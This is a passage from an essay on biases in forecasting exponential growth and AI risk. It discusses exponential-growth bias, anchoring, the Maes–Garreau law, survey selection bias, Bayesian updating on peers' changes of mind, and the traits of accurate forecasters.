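Charts have had mixed results in helping people estimate exponential growth. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also underestimated growth during the pandemic, but some of their estimates were close when the chart had a logarithmic scale. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, estimated that about a third of a representative US sample had the bias in full, and found that a simple graphical aid didn't help. Restating growth as a decreasing quantity may work better. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*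 reports much smaller errors for decreasing series, so forecasters could try describing how much land is left per robot.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that households with stronger exponential growth bias borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other differences.

This evidence is about intuition, and a forecaster with a spreadsheet needn't make the same mistake. The bias therefore better explains why the public might dismiss explosive growth than why superforecasters do. People who do the calculation are more likely to go wrong by choosing a bad doubling time or assuming the growth continues for too long, as Etzler's forecast showed.

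### Anchoring

People's estimates also tend to move towards any number they have just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Anchoring may explain much of the effect of answer format in the public survey linked to the 2022 tournament. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Examples of very unlikely events may have lowered the second group's answers. The format itself may also matter, because people mostly see long odds in contexts like lotteries.

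Tournament participants may also have been anchored. Their background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The median AI expert then gave a 3% chance of extinction, while the superforecasters, who had the same list, gave 0.38%. The list can't explain this gap unless it affected the experts much more. Organisers could test for anchoring by giving participants different lists.

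### Predicting technology within one's own lifetime

Some people also suspect that forecasters predict great technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, inspired partly by Pattie Maes of MIT, who had compared predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers with the predictors' ages. Each predicted date reportedly fell around the predictor's seventieth birthday, but according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

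Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Sotala had also tested a weaker version of the law in *AI timeline predictions* by counting the predictions that AI would arrive before the predictor turned 80. There were 31 out of 65, or 19 out of 46 when he counted each person only once. The law also implies that older people should expect AI sooner, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted waiting time (−0.017).

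AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for technologies that could save the predictor's life. Microscopic medical robots would be one such technology, so forecasts of nanotechnology would be a fairer test of the law than forecasts of AI.

Armstrong and Sotala found more evidence of a habit of predicting that AI is about 20 years away. Of 95 predictions, 34 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Twenty years is soon enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecaster is unlikely to be embarrassed. Joy's forecast of assemblers "within the next 20 years" fits the habit. But a forecast can come from habit and still be good. A 2006 forecast that human-level AI was 20 years away looks much better now than it did in 2012.

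The same paper mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala seem to have misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert, so Moravec and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by field. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. People who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it, so part of this difference may come from who enters the field.

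### Who takes part, and what they stand to gain

Selection bias also affects surveys. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, several groups of respondents probably included too many people who expected human-level AI soon. Differences in response rates can have a large effect. If 20% of a field is worried about AI, and 30% of the worried people answer a survey but only 10% of the others do, worried people will make up 43% of the respondents. A bigger survey wouldn't fix this, so even the 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) may not be typical of their field.

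Open Philanthropy could have tilted the 2023 project towards concern, since its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the material the sceptics read. But the sceptics' median forecast barely moved, so any influence on them seems to have been weak.

Professional and financial interests could bias forecasts in either direction. An AI company can attract investors by predicting rapid growth and avoid regulation by playing down the danger. A safety researcher may depend on funders who take the danger seriously, while a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. Rosenberg and colleagues list social incentives among the possible causes of the disagreement but didn't measure them.

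The 2022 tournament offers some indirect evidence about forecasters' motives. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. These believers may have indulged their existing beliefs when nobody could soon prove them wrong, but people who sincerely expected the danger to come late would also give extreme forecasts only for the distant future. Sincere belief doesn't explain as easily why they misjudged other people's forecasts, though that could come from talking mostly to people who agreed with them.

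### When peers change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how participants would react if particular groups changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. The table shows how informative each event would be, as a percentage of the maximum, which is the information gained by finding out whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

| Event | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
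| Superforecasters change their minds | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers change their minds | 0% | 2.43% |

The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers was the second most informative.

This may look like tribal loyalty, but it can be a sensible use of evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1%. The sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that other superforecasters will become worried if a catastrophe is coming, and a 5% chance that they will if it isn't. If they do become worried, the sceptic's estimate should rise to

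(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.11

If the sceptic thinks alignment researchers are equally likely to change their minds in either case, the sceptic should ignore such a change because it carries no information. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared.

This reasoning works best when peers judge the evidence independently. If ten superforecasters change their minds after reading the same report, their agreement gives the sceptic only one report's worth of evidence. And if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, good evidence may have no effect.

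### What makes a good forecaster

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in world politics over two years. The most accurate forecasters tended to do well on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and to be open to evidence against their views. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often.

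In the same series of tournaments, less than an hour of training in probability, including how to use base rates, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The researchers assigned the training at random, so this is better evidence of causation than the link with personality.

These results cover short periods. In a later competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite as evidence of superforecasters' skill, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and nearer events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find.

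Practice with base rates probably carries over worst to forecasting self-replicating machines, since no reference class contains a robot factory that copies itself. Openness to contrary evidence should carry over better, but only if the evidence arrives in time. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts do best when they repeat a task, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. Forecasters can't repeat the arrival of the first replicator, but they can break the problem into questions they can later check, such as how fast a 3D printer will work in 2028 and what share of its own parts it will make.

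Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that needs mostly effort and money from work that needs a new idea, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. People can often predict how long the first kind will take, but rarely the second. Building thousands more robot factories of a type that already works would mostly take effort, so a skilled forecaster could probably predict the timing fairly well. Building the first factory that makes its own advanced chips, or the first microscopic machine that can digest a leaf, may depend on ideas nobody has had yet.
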